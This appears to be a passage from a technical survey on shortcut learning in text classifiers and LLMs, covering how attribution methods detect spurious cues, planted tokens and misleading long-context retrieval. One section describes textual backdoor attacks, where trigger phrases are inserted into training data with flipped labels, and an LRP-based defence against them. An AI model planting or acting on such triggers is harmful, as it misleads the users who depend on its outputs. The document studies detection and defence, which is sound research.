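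The researchers also found a previously unreported cue in a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Apart from known hate-speech terms, the tokens that integrated gradients scored highest in misclassified tweets included "you", "the", "@" and punctuation marks. Masking "you" changed 13.6% of BERT's predictions for tweets containing it, and masking "the" changed 12.7%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. "You" may be partly relevant to the task, since insults are often addressed to someone, but it is hard to say the same of "the".

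### Place names in translated text

A classifier can also rely on the subject of a text when its task is to judge the style. Translations differ slightly from texts originally written in the same language, and linguists call these differences "translationese". *Explaining Translationese* (Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2022) studied classifiers for detecting translationese, using 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half of them originally German and half translated from Spanish.

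A BERT model fine-tuned to distinguish original German from translations from Spanish was 92.2% accurate, while an SVM using 108 hand-designed features was 73.2% accurate. The researchers computed integrated gradients for the test paragraphs and ranked the tokens by their average score. "Nicaragua", "bilbao" and "colombia" were among the strongest signs of a translation, and "stuttgart" was a sign of original German. Speakers of Spanish and German tend to mention different places, so BERT could sometimes classify a paragraph by its subject without detecting any effect of translation.

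The list also contained tokens that may be real signs of translation. One was "sagte" ("said"), a past tense more common in written German than in speech. Translators may have preferred it when putting Spanish speeches into writing. The semicolon also pointed to translation, but this could be an accident of the data or a trace of Spanish punctuation. The bullet point, which pointed to original German, looks more like a formatting accident.

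A rare token can have a high average score, so the ranking does not show how much of BERT's accuracy comes from place names. Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, tried to measure this on the same data. They first had software sort the paragraphs into topics without access to the labels. They then calculated how well the topics matched the labels:

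alignment = (1/*M*) · Σₜ max(*O*ₜ, *T*ₜ)

Here *M* is the total number of paragraphs, and *O*ₜ and *T*ₜ are the numbers of originals and translations in topic *t*. The alignment is the accuracy of a rule that gives every paragraph the more common label in its topic. If there are two equally large topics, one three-quarters originals and the other three-quarters translations, the alignment is 0.75.

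The researchers used one program with between 2 and 500 topics and another that produced 207. The alignment ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. They suggest treating 0.62 as a "topic floor", meaning that an accuracy below 62% is no evidence that a classifier has detected translation. Chance explains little of this figure. If 207 equally large topics were unrelated to the labels, the alignment would be about 0.53, because the larger class in each topic always counts as correct.

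Topic might predict the label better than 0.62, so Borah and colleagues go too far in calling that figure an upper bound. Their method assigns each paragraph to just one topic, and a classifier that uses individual names might get more information from the subject. The figure also describes the data, and does not show whether BERT uses the topics.

To test BERT itself, they used software to replace the names of people, places and organisations with general tags.

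| Names in the training text | Names in the test text | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 92% |
| Kept | Masked | 90% |
| Masked | Kept | 89% |
| Masked | Masked | 89% |

Masking the names lowered accuracy by about three points at most, so they account for only a small part of BERT's success. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the software found only 42% of the names in a hand-labelled sample. After masking, the highest-scoring tokens still included some place words, such as "alpen" ("Alps"), but more past-tense verbs had replaced the Spanish place names.

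In another experiment, Borah and colleagues replaced every word with its grammatical category, such as "article" or "noun". A BERT model trained on these categories was 78% accurate, well above the topic floor. Grammar is therefore a strong clue to whether a text was translated, although this does not prove that the original BERT model used it.

Later researchers have tried to avoid topic cues from the start. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained SVMs on features such as punctuation, sentence length and the frequency of function words like "the" and "of" to study whether text written by LLMs resembles translated text. Their English classifier was 99.4% accurate on a standard collection of parliamentary texts, and 94.2% accurate with the same amount of training data from a stricter collection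 that includes only speakers confirmed as native.

The English classifier trained on the standard collection labelled some LLM-written English as translated, but the one trained on the stricter collection labelled almost none as translated. Valentini and colleagues suggest that noise specific to the standard collection may explain the first classifier's labels. If so, even a classifier that sees no topic words can learn an accidental cue. Accuracy was lower on the stricter collection, but this doesn't prove that the first classifier relied on such a cue, since the stricter collection may simply be harder to classify.

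### An argument test that BERT passed without the argument

Researchers can also find a shortcut without relevance explanations. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, did so by counting words and changing the test data. In their task, a model receives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and must choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The reason supports the claim if other search engines do not redirect to Google, but not if they all do.

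BERT's best result in 20 training runs was 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the knowledge needed for this score, so they looked for words that predicted the correct answer. In 64% of the examples, "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and in 61% of those examples the assumption with "not" was correct.

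The word "not" is too weak a cue to explain BERT's score by itself. Choosing the assumption with "not" and guessing otherwise would be about 57% accurate over the whole dataset, but less than 52% accurate on the test set because the word was much less informative there. Niven and Kao found many other cues, including "is", "do" and "are" and combinations such as "will not".

Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the assumptions alone, leaving out the claim and the reason. Nobody could solve the task properly from the assumptions alone, yet BERT's best run reached 71%. The best run reached 75% with the reason added and 73% with the claim added instead. They added these gains of four and two points to the 71% and concluded that cues explained the entire 77%. That calculation is shaky because it combines the best runs of separate experiments. The median with the reason added was 57%, lower than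 the 67.5% for the assumptions alone.

Their altered test set provides much better evidence. For each example, it adds a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other assumption correct. A rule that ignores the claim gives the same answer for both versions, so it gets one of the two right and its accuracy is exactly 50%.

| Test set | BERT's median accuracy | BERT's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
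| Original | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| With negated copies added | 50.5% | 53.3% |

BERT had therefore learned almost nothing about how the claim and the assumptions fit together. A heatmap might not have shown this, because "not" can be essential to an assumption's meaning, so a reader could easily take a high score for "not" as a sign of understanding.

In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, published in The Gradient, Benjamin Heinzerling compared BERT's result to the horse's and recommended testing every new dataset in similar ways. Developers could leave out part of the input, shuffle the words or replace the nouns and verbs at random. If a model's accuracy hardly falls, the dataset probably contains cues that let the model do without the missing information.

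Niven and Kao's scores are for a model from 2018, but tests with incomplete input still reveal cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found them in 2026 by deleting the nouns from sentence pairs. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of medical speech recordings, cites a more extreme case, in which a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings. This was probably because the recording conditions differed between patients and healthy speakers.

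## Planted tokens as a test of explanation methods

With real text, nobody knows which tokens a classifier relied on, so it is hard to say whether an explanation highlights the right ones. Methods can also contradict each other, as *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows with BERT's prediction for a sentence from a film review. The gradient norm gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any token, while gradient times input gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that BERT relied on actors' names would not know which method to trust.

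The researchers therefore planted tokens that determined the label, much like adding a watermark to one class of pictures. They trained classifiers to rely on these tokens and checked how often each explanation method ranked them first.

### How the test works

Bastings and colleagues used three English datasets with two classes each. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long on average. IMDB contains full reviews, about ten times as long. Wikipedia Toxicity contains Wikipedia editors' comments, 9% of which are labelled toxic.

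The researchers added nonsense tokens to the model's vocabulary, so the tokens had no earlier meaning and did not appear in the original texts. They then copied randomly chosen texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and labeled the copies by a fixed rule, regardless of what the text said. These synthetic examples made each training set 20% larger. The researchers tried three kinds of rule.

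| Shortcut | Rule | Natural counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | One token means class 0, another means class 1 | "Nobody" as a sign of contradiction |
| Token in context | The same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is present | A number that is a rating only if "out of 10" is also there |
| Ordered pair | Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label | The order of the numbers in "3 out of 10" |

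Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a summary with the same title, illustrate the ordered pair with the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". The sentence "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" belongs to class 0, the negative class, because "zeroa" comes first. With "zeroa" alone, the sentence keeps its original positive label. For the two rules that need more than one token, the researchers also put single planted tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

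The models trained with the shortcut relied on the planted tokens. They scored at least 99.7% on a test set made up entirely of synthetic examples, whereas control models trained only on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts helped to predict the label. On ordinary test texts, the shortcut models were on average at most 0.6 points less accurate than the control models, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the shortcut.

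The second check prevents a mistake that *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) identified in earlier work. An image test had placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that revealed the class, and relied on the assumption that a correct heatmap must highlight only the background. A model that Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained on those pictures could classify them accurately from the animal alone or from the background alone, so a heatmap that highlighted the animal could have been correct.

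### Precision and mean rank

Bastings and colleagues ranked the tokens of each synthetic test example by relevance and calculated two measures. The first is precision at *k*, where *k* is the number of planted tokens in the rule:

precision@*k* = (1/*N*) · Σ (number of planted tokens among the top *k*) / *k*

*N* is the number of test examples. For a single token, *k* is 1 and precision is the share of texts in which the token ranks first. For the other two rules, *k* is 2. The second measure, mean rank, is the average position of the lowest-ranked planted token, or how far down the list a reader must go on average to find them all.

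If the two planted tokens rank 1st and 15th, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 15. If they rank 1st and 3rd, precision is still 0.5, but the rank is 3. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a mean rank of 1 or 2, depending on the rule. A random ranking had a precision of at most 0.10.

### The best method for BERT was not the best for an LSTM

The table gives the range of BERT's precision scores over the three collections. All the methods explain the logit. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

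| Method, for BERT | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
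| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

The gradient norm was clearly the best method for BERT. It reached at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of collection and rule, and its lowest score was 0.87, for the token-in-context rule in long IMDB reviews. LIME was almost perfect on single tokens but often missed one token of a pair. In IMDB reviews with the token-in-context rule, its precision was 0.77 and its mean rank was 97, so the missing token was often far down the list. A reader who saw only one nonsense token might still become suspicious, but could easily misunderstand the rule.

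The researchers repeated the test with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time.

| Method, for the LSTM | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.79–0.95 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

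Here the gradient norm usually found only one token of a pair, while gradient times input, which did badly on BERT, found every single token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because it has residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, but they did not test this.

A method that did well on single tokens could still do poorly on harder rules. For the LSTM on IMDB reviews, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 for single tokens to 0.35 for tokens in context. All results come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

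### Why the details of a method matter

In BERT, each token has 768 gradient values. Averaging them, unlike taking a norm, lets positive and negative values cancel. For example, +3 and −3 average to 0, although their absolute values sum to 6.

Averaging the gradient values for a word embedding should fail in BERT for a mathematical reason. Before its first attention layer, BERT normalises the embedding at each position, which includes subtracting the mean, so raising all 768 values by the same amount leaves the model's output unchanged. The gradient values must therefore add up to zero, and their average contains only rounding error.

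The sign of a score causes another problem. On IMDB, gradient times input ranked the single planted token first in 59% of the reviews, but the token's mean rank was 106. Its mean rank in the other 41% must therefore have been about 257, near the end of the list for a review of average length. The figures for SST-2 and Toxicity follow the same pattern. The method apparently gave the token a score of large magnitude in most texts, but often with the wrong sign.

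A reader looking for strong colours of either kind might therefore have noticed the token, but one looking only for evidence for the label would have missed it. The gradient norm avoids this problem because it has no sign.

Bastings and colleagues attribute a poor result in an earlier study to averaging over the embedding instead of taking the norm. In that study, by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, gradients and integrated gradients ranked a planted token first in only 12–13% of SST-2 examples. Averaging probably contributed to the result for plain gradients, but it can't be the full explanation, because Bastings and colleagues' own averaged gradients found the token in 41–43% of SST-2 examples. For integrated gradients, averaging instead of summing doesn't change the ranking, since it only divides each token's total by 768. The baseline or some other difference between the two experiments must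 have mattered there.

For BERT, the precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For single tokens in SST-2, it was 0.29 with a baseline of zeros, 0.71 with the mask token, and 0.79 with the padding token. But for ordered pairs, the padding token was the worst of the three, at 0.14. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered precision, for example from 0.70 to 0.28 for single tokens in Toxicity with the mask token as the baseline. Increasing the number of points on the path from 100 to 1,000 usually made almost no difference.

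On the same Toxicity test, LIME's precision rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies to 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. LIME also usually did better when it replaced words with the token for unknown words instead of the token for hidden words. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because only the unknown-word token appears during fine-tuning.

### Has anyone tested LRP this way?

Bastings and colleagues did not test LRP. Plain LRP is equivalent to gradient times input in simple networks, so the poor results of gradient times input on BERT are a reason to be wary of plain LRP. They are only weak evidence about AttnLRP, because it has its own rules for attention and normalisation.

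There appears to be no published test of AttnLRP with planted tokens. The closest experiment with another version of LRP comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a trigger in the training data. In *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) inserted trigger words, or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", into 15% of the training texts of one class and changed their labels. BERT then gave the attacker's label to 90–100% of texts containing the trigger. The researchers computed relevance scores with partial LRP, an earlier variant, and flagged words whose scores exceeded a threshold.

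Across four collections, this found 65% of the trigger words, but only 16% of the flagged words were triggers. These figures are not comparable with precision@*k*, because the threshold could flag any number of words and a second model first filtered out texts that looked harmless. Despite the low precision, masking all the flagged words reduced the attack's success rate by 80 points on average and ordinary accuracy by only 2.9 points. But five false alarms for each real trigger would be a serious nuisance for a person looking for the cause of a prediction.

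The method also worked less well when a text contained several triggers. On offensive tweets, a version of the defence that used only the text being classified reduced the attack's success by 61 points with one trigger but only 24 points with three. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance was divided among the triggers, as it would be among the fragments of a copyright line. They also suspect that relevance scores are unreliable for rare tokens. They did not compare partial LRP with other relevance methods.

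AttnLRP has been more successful in a different kind of test on LLMs. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which a model produced a wrong token. The researchers masked input tokens one at a time, starting with the highest relevance score, until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with the value-only method of Ali and colleagues, and 3.7 with plain gradients. The result shows that AttnLRP finds tokens that affect the output. But masking can also change an output by making the text unnatural, and nobody knew in advance which tokens had caused the errors.

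Arras and colleagues did have a correct answer for each example in their test with verbs, but it came from a grammar program that identified the subject, which is the word a good model should use. A planted token with both checks instead shows which word the model does use. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews for a language model, but it compared a new method with LIME and integrated gradients, so it does not fill the gap for AttnLRP.

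### Are planted tokens too easy to find?

A real watermark is usually a weaker cue than a planted token. The Chinese copyright line in the constructed film reviews, for example, spans several tokens and also appears in some negative reviews, whereas Bastings and colleagues' planted tokens are whole vocabulary items that always determine the label. Filippova and Ebert describe finding single planted tokens as an easy task for these methods, so a high score is a minimum requirement and does not guarantee success with natural cues.

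Researchers use perfect cues because weaker ones have no single correct score. Zhou, Booth and colleagues demonstrate this with Shapley values. Suppose a planted watermark alone lets a model classify every picture correctly, the rest of the picture alone allows 80% accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. The watermark raises accuracy by 50 points if it is added first and by 20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 35. The rest of the picture raises accuracy by 30 points if added first and not at all if added second, an average of 15. The watermark should receive 35/50, or 70%, of the total.

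But another model with the same accuracy might use only the watermark, and then the watermark should receive 100%. The data and overall accuracy therefore show only that the correct share is between 70% and 100%. When Zhou, Booth and colleagues varied the strength of planted image cues in this way, SHAP's scores for watermarks moved in the expected direction. Most other combinations of method and cue showed no clear trend.

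Precision@*k* has a related problem with partial cues. In the constructed classifier, the mark always adds 2.77 to the log-odds. If a harsh word contributes −4.0, a correct explanation that ranks scores by absolute value should put that word first and the mark second, but Precision@1 would count this as a failure. A test with partial cues would have to compare the mark's score with its measured effect instead of requiring the mark to rank first in every review.

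Some evidence suggests that relevance scores reflect how strongly a cue in text correlates with the label. In the Yelp experiment with the word "honestly", Zhou, Tang and colleagues found that the planted word's average SHAP values moved closer to zero as its correlation with the rating weakened. But the researchers already knew which word to look at, and they did not measure how often it would have stood out to someone who didn't know.

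#### From planted tokens to real ratings

In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) planted a token-in-context rule in SST-2, then looked for ratings such as "3 out of 10" in ordinary IMDB reviews. For each text, they made a list with one entry per vocabulary item and recorded the relevance of the five highest-scoring tokens. They then clustered these lists, much as SpRAy clusters heatmaps.

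The table shows the group that best matched the cue. Precision is the share of texts in that group that contained the cue, and recall is the share of all texts with the cue that were in the group. The last row uses BERT's final hidden states instead of relevance scores.

| What the groups were based on | Planted tokens: precision, recall | Real ratings: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.50 |
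| Integrated gradients | 1.00, 0.85 | 0.13, 0.16 |
| Final hidden states | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.12, 0.58 |

All three approaches did well on the planted tokens, but only the gradient norm produced a useful group for the real ratings. Ratings appeared in 245 of the 2,500 reviews examined, or about 10%, so the 13% precision of integrated gradients was hardly better than choosing reviews at random. This supports the objection that planted tokens are too easy. It also supports Bastings and colleagues' choice of the gradient norm for BERT, since it was still the best method for a cue that nobody had planted.

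The recall of 0.50 is harder to interpret. Most of the rated reviews outside the group had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens. The explanation may have missed a cue that BERT used, or BERT may have relied mainly on the wording of those reviews. The second is plausible because reversing the rating changed only a minority of BERT's labels in the experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues. They also found a number among the top five tokens more often with integrated gradients than with plain gradients, so the failure of integrated gradients here may depend on its settings or on the grouping step.

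The same approach found an accidental cue in the Toxicity collection. More than 1% of the test comments were automatic messages beginning with "redirect talk:", and BERT apparently treated this phrase as strong evidence that a comment was not toxic.

#### Ordinary words as planted cues

Using existing words can also make the test more realistic. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote male, female and non-binary versions of each. The versions differed only in their gendered words, and BERT had to identify the version. Integrated gradients consistently did best among the relevance methods tested on BERT, which seems to contradict Bastings and colleagues.

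However, the two studies measured different things. Wilming and colleagues calculated the share of all relevance that fell on the gendered words. Suppose a method scores the decisive word 5 and each of 19 other words 1. It ranks the decisive word first but gives it only 21% of the total relevance. A method that scores the other words 0.1 each also ranks the decisive word first, but gives it 72% of the total. A gradient norm can therefore rank words well even if it concentrates relevance poorly.

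The correct answers in *GECOBench* are also less certain. BERT could have learned during pretraining to associate words such as "kitchen" with women, and might use those words even though they don't help in this task. If it does, an explanation that highlights "kitchen" is faithful to the model, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Wilming and colleagues accept this because they define correctness by the data instead of by what the model uses.

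Zhou, Booth and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning random labels to beer reviews. They then replaced every article with "the" in reviews labelled positive and with "a" in those labelled negative, so that only these words indicated the label. An LSTM with an attention layer was over 97% accurate. But these words received only 8.6% of the total attention weight, which some researchers use as an explanation, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. Attention weights can therefore fail to reveal even a perfect cue if it consists of ordinary words.

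In a harder version, only the articles in the first half of each review indicated the label. Over 11 training runs, those articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. This large variation is a reason for caution about Bastings and colleagues' single run, although they used other explanation methods.

#### Finding a cue and raising a false alarm

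Bastings and colleagues measured whether a method finds a token that the model uses, but not how often it highlights the same token in a model that does not use it. Clark and colleagues showed with image watermarks that a method can highlight a conspicuous feature whether or not the model uses it. The planted tokens might be conspicuous too, because the model learns their embeddings only during fine-tuning.

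As with the image watermarks, a better control would be a model trained with the same tokens spread equally over both classes. If the gradient norm still ranked those tokens first, its high precision on the shortcut models would be much less impressive. The gradient norm also succeeded with real ratings, which suggests that new embeddings don't fully explain its results, but that test had no control model either.

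Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real classifier. The analyst trains a similar model that is guaranteed to use a known cue, then checks whether the chosen explanation method finds it. For the Chinese copyright line, an analyst could plant a string of several rare characters in reviews from other sites, once as a perfect cue and once in the 80/20 proportions. The perfect cue would test whether the method can find the string, and the weaker cue would test whether the string's score matches the effect of deleting it.

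## Large language models: actor names in reviews and a hidden passkey

An LLM reads a text from left to right and generates its answer one token at a time. The fixed reading order lets researchers see when a cue takes effect. But each generated token is a separate prediction that depends on the tokens before it, so it is less obvious what a list of relevance scores explains.

### How an actor's name can settle the label early

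In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts with a known effect on the label, to study what happens inside the model between reading the name and giving the label. They found that certain attention heads focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Each attention layer has several heads, each of which has its own queries, keys and values and adds its result to the hidden state.

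"Before" has an exact meaning here, because each position in an LLM can use only itself and earlier positions. Suppose a review begins "Jane Roe stars in this thriller". The hidden states at those words are the same whether the rest of the review is praise or complaint. If a head already favours "positive" there, the reviewer's opinion can't be the reason. This analysis doesn't work for BERT, because its attention runs in both directions, so the hidden state at the name can contain information from the last sentence.

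Later attention heads can add evidence from the reviewer's opinions to the early push from an actor's name. The label depends on the total, so the name is most likely to decide it when those opinions are mild.

Controlling the names makes it easier to find the attention heads responsible, because a researcher can make two copies of a review that differ only in the name. In a standard method called activation patching, the researcher runs the model on both copies, then repeats the first run with one head's output replaced by its output from the second. Suppose the gap between the positive and negative logits is +1.5 for the first copy and −0.5 for the second. If patching a single head lowers the gap from +1.5 to +0.3, that head accounts for 1.2 of the 2.0 difference between the names. Patching a head that attends to the name but doesn't affect the label would leave the gap at +1.5.

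### From a head back to a token

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* turns this finding into an explanation method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which traces the intermediate decisions of attention heads back to the input tokens. LRP instead starts from the final output.

The arithmetic of attention makes this kind of tracing possible. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so its direct effect on the label can be divided exactly among the positions it draws on. A simple version of the calculation has three steps:

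1. Take the head's attention weight *a*ᵢ and value *v*ᵢ for each position *i*.
2. Multiply the value by the head's output matrix *W*, which gives what that position adds to the hidden state per unit of attention.
3. Measure how far the result favours one label over the other, using the final layer's weights for the two labels.

Leaving normalisation aside, the score is

*R*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ · (*w*₊ − *w*₋) · *Wv*ᵢ

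Here *w*₊ and *w*₋ are the final layer's weights for the positive and negative labels. The table shows invented values for one head.

| Token | Attention weight | Push towards "positive" per unit of attention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's name | 0.7 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| "dull" | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The head adds 1.2 to the logit gap, and the name by itself contributes more than 1.2. The attention weights alone would not show that "dull" counts against the positive label.

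Each of these scores is for a token position, and after the first layer a position also holds information from earlier tokens. A high score for "stars" in "Jane Roe stars" could therefore come from the name, so anyone looking for a cue should also check the neighbouring tokens.

The researchers found HTA effective at detecting shortcuts in LLMs. One possible advantage is that HTA examines the early push separately, whereas an explanation of the final output combines it with the effects of everything the model reads later. That advantage would be smaller for the Chinese copyright line in the constructed reviews, because the line comes at the end, after the model has read all the opinions.

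### Switching the heads off

Eshuijs and colleagues could also reduce the effect of the shortcut by deactivating the heads involved. In the invented example, setting the head's output to zero removes its direct contribution of 1.2 to the positive label. Deactivating a head gives stronger evidence than a high score because it changes what the model does. However, it also removes the head's response to "dull", and other heads may still respond to the name.

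*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows why researchers should be careful about giving heads labels such as "shortcut head". Alam tested a method for finding heads responsible for social bias in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models were asked, for example, whether men or women are more trustworthy, and an answer counted as unfair if it chose a group. On Qwen, the heads' bias scores correlated at −0.95 with scores based only on answer length, which suggested that the method had found heads that respond to length.

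Alam then put the same questions in prompts that asked for long or short answers. Among the short answers, length explained 1% of the variation in the selected heads' scores. Across all the answers, the choice of prompt explained 64%. Switching off the selected heads did not reduce the share of unfair answers. In one condition that share seemed to fall by about 13 percentage points, but 31% of the model's output could no longer be classified as fair or unfair, so the apparent improvement came from damage to the model.

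The actor study has a firmer basis than Alam's because its researchers controlled the cue, and an actor's name can change while the opinions in the review stay the same. In Alam's short answers, the unfair label coincided with the mention of a social group in 59 of 60 cases, so Alam could not tell from the data which of the two a head responded to. Anyone who switches off heads should still compare the result with switching off random heads in the same layers, as Alam did, and check that the model's other answers remain sensible.

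### A correct passkey and a misleading room number

A generative model can also take a correct answer from the wrong part of a text. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who adapted LRP to Mamba, describe a possible case from a "needle-in-a-haystack" test, in which the model must retrieve a fact hidden in a long, irrelevant text.

The fact was a passkey, surrounded by repeated filler sentences such as "The grass is green." The researchers used texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and placed the passkey at eleven different depths. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, had to complete the phrase "The passkey is".

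Such tests normally count correct answers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues added a measure called explanation-based retrieval accuracy, which checks whether the most relevant tokens are at the passkey's position. They looked at the two highest-scoring tokens because the top one was usually the token immediately before the one being generated. In the main test, the relevance scores pointed to the passkey, so the model appeared to be using the right sentence.

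The researchers also give an example in which the model apparently did not use the real passkey. Near the start, the text says "Pass the key to room 6300." The real passkey, also 6300, appears much later. The model answered correctly, but when the researchers computed an explanation for the token "300", the relevance was on the room number. They concluded that this was Clever Hans behaviour.

The conclusion rests on one heatmap. The two numbers were identical, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do not report changing either number to see whether the answer changed. If they had changed the room number to 6400 and the model had then answered 6400, the case would be much stronger.

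The tokenizer splits 6300 into "6" and "300". When the model predicts "300", it has already generated "6", so it could complete the number by copying what followed an earlier "6", in either the room number or the passkey. The model may have used the passkey sentence to choose "6" and the room number only to finish the answer. A heatmap for "300" can't rule this out, so the researchers would also need one for "6".

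### Correct answers in long-context tests

Even if the heatmap was misleading, the example exposes a weakness in the test. If the model could have gotten the answer from somewhere else, a correct answer doesn't show that it used the intended sentence.

Some tests come close to meeting this condition. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) inserts a sentence containing a random six-digit "magic number" and treats a correct answer as proof that the model relied on that sentence. This is reasonable if the number appears only once, since a blind guess would be right about one time in a million. But real documents often repeat facts, and the model may know some of them from training.

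One alternative is to make the model cite its evidence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long text in which one line mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years. The model must name the character who cannot eat brandade, which contains fish. The answer "Stuart" is enough to pass an ordinary test, but this one also has a stricter score that requires the number of the line about his diet.

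The tests covered 13 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, with texts of up to a million characters. Scoring only the answers would have hidden two problems. When a question depended on two separate facts, models sometimes gave the right answer but cited only part of the evidence. The gap between the ordinary and the stricter score also widened when the text contradicted facts the models had learned in training.

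However, a citation is also generated text. In the passkey example, a model could copy the number from the sentence about the room and then cite the sentence that mentions a passkey, because that sentence fits the question. A correct citation shows that the model can identify suitable evidence, but testing whether it used that evidence still requires changing the text.

Relevance on distant tokens can be misleading too. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had Mamba, Llama 2 and Llama 3 summarise texts of up to about 8,000 tokens. Llama 2's relevance was spread most evenly across the text, but its most relevant tokens were mostly line breaks and the marker that opens a text. Its output also turned into repeated, meaningless tokens once the text exceeded about 4,000 tokens, the length it was trained for. An even spread of relevance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses distant information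 well. An analyst has to check which distant tokens are relevant as well as how far away they are.

### Which output does the explanation explain?

With a prompted classifier that answers with a single letter, there is one prediction to explain and only the prompt can receive relevance. With a longer answer, each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that relevance scores for such answers have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things:

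- the score being explained, such as a logit or a probability
- what stays fixed during the calculation
- the output being explained, such as one token or a whole sentence
- how the model generates its output
- which tokens can receive relevance.

Nguyen calls this specification an attribution contract. The table shows three common versions.

| Question | Output explained | Tokens that can receive relevance |
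|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict this token? | One token | The prompt and earlier generated tokens |
| What in the prompt mattered, given the answer so far? | One token | The prompt |
| What in the prompt led to the answer? | The whole answer | The prompt |

For example, an LLM translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The first version assigns much of the relevance for "noir" to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. The second keeps the generated words in the input but assigns them no relevance, and "black" gets the highest score. Both explanations can be correct, since the first includes the influence of the generated words and the second covers only the prompt.

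Reading the first kind of explanation as if it were the second is a mistake that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model's summary of a document includes a false statement, and a developer finds that most of the relevance for a token in that statement falls on the preceding words of the summary. This shows only that those words helped to predict the token, not that the document had nothing to do with the error. To find out which part of the document contributed, the developer should hold the generated words fixed and assign relevance only to the document.

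Nguyen measured how much difference this makes on 120 factual questions. The model was OLMoE-1B-7B, and the explanation method was integrated gradients. When all tokens could receive relevance, it was distributed as follows, ignoring signs:

| Part of the input | Share of relevance |
|---|---|
| Formatting markers | 36% |
| Tokens the model had generated | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| General instructions | 10% |

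The model's own words therefore received slightly more relevance than the question. Excluding them also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared, on average, only 56% of their five highest-scoring tokens. Deleting the generated tokens' scores from the first explanation doesn't correct it, because integrated gradients follows a different path when those tokens stay at their real values.

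The explanation also depended on the score being explained. Rankings of the prompt's words based on a token's logit and on the same token's probability had a correlation of only 0.62. Two analysts who chose different scores could therefore disagree about which words mattered most.

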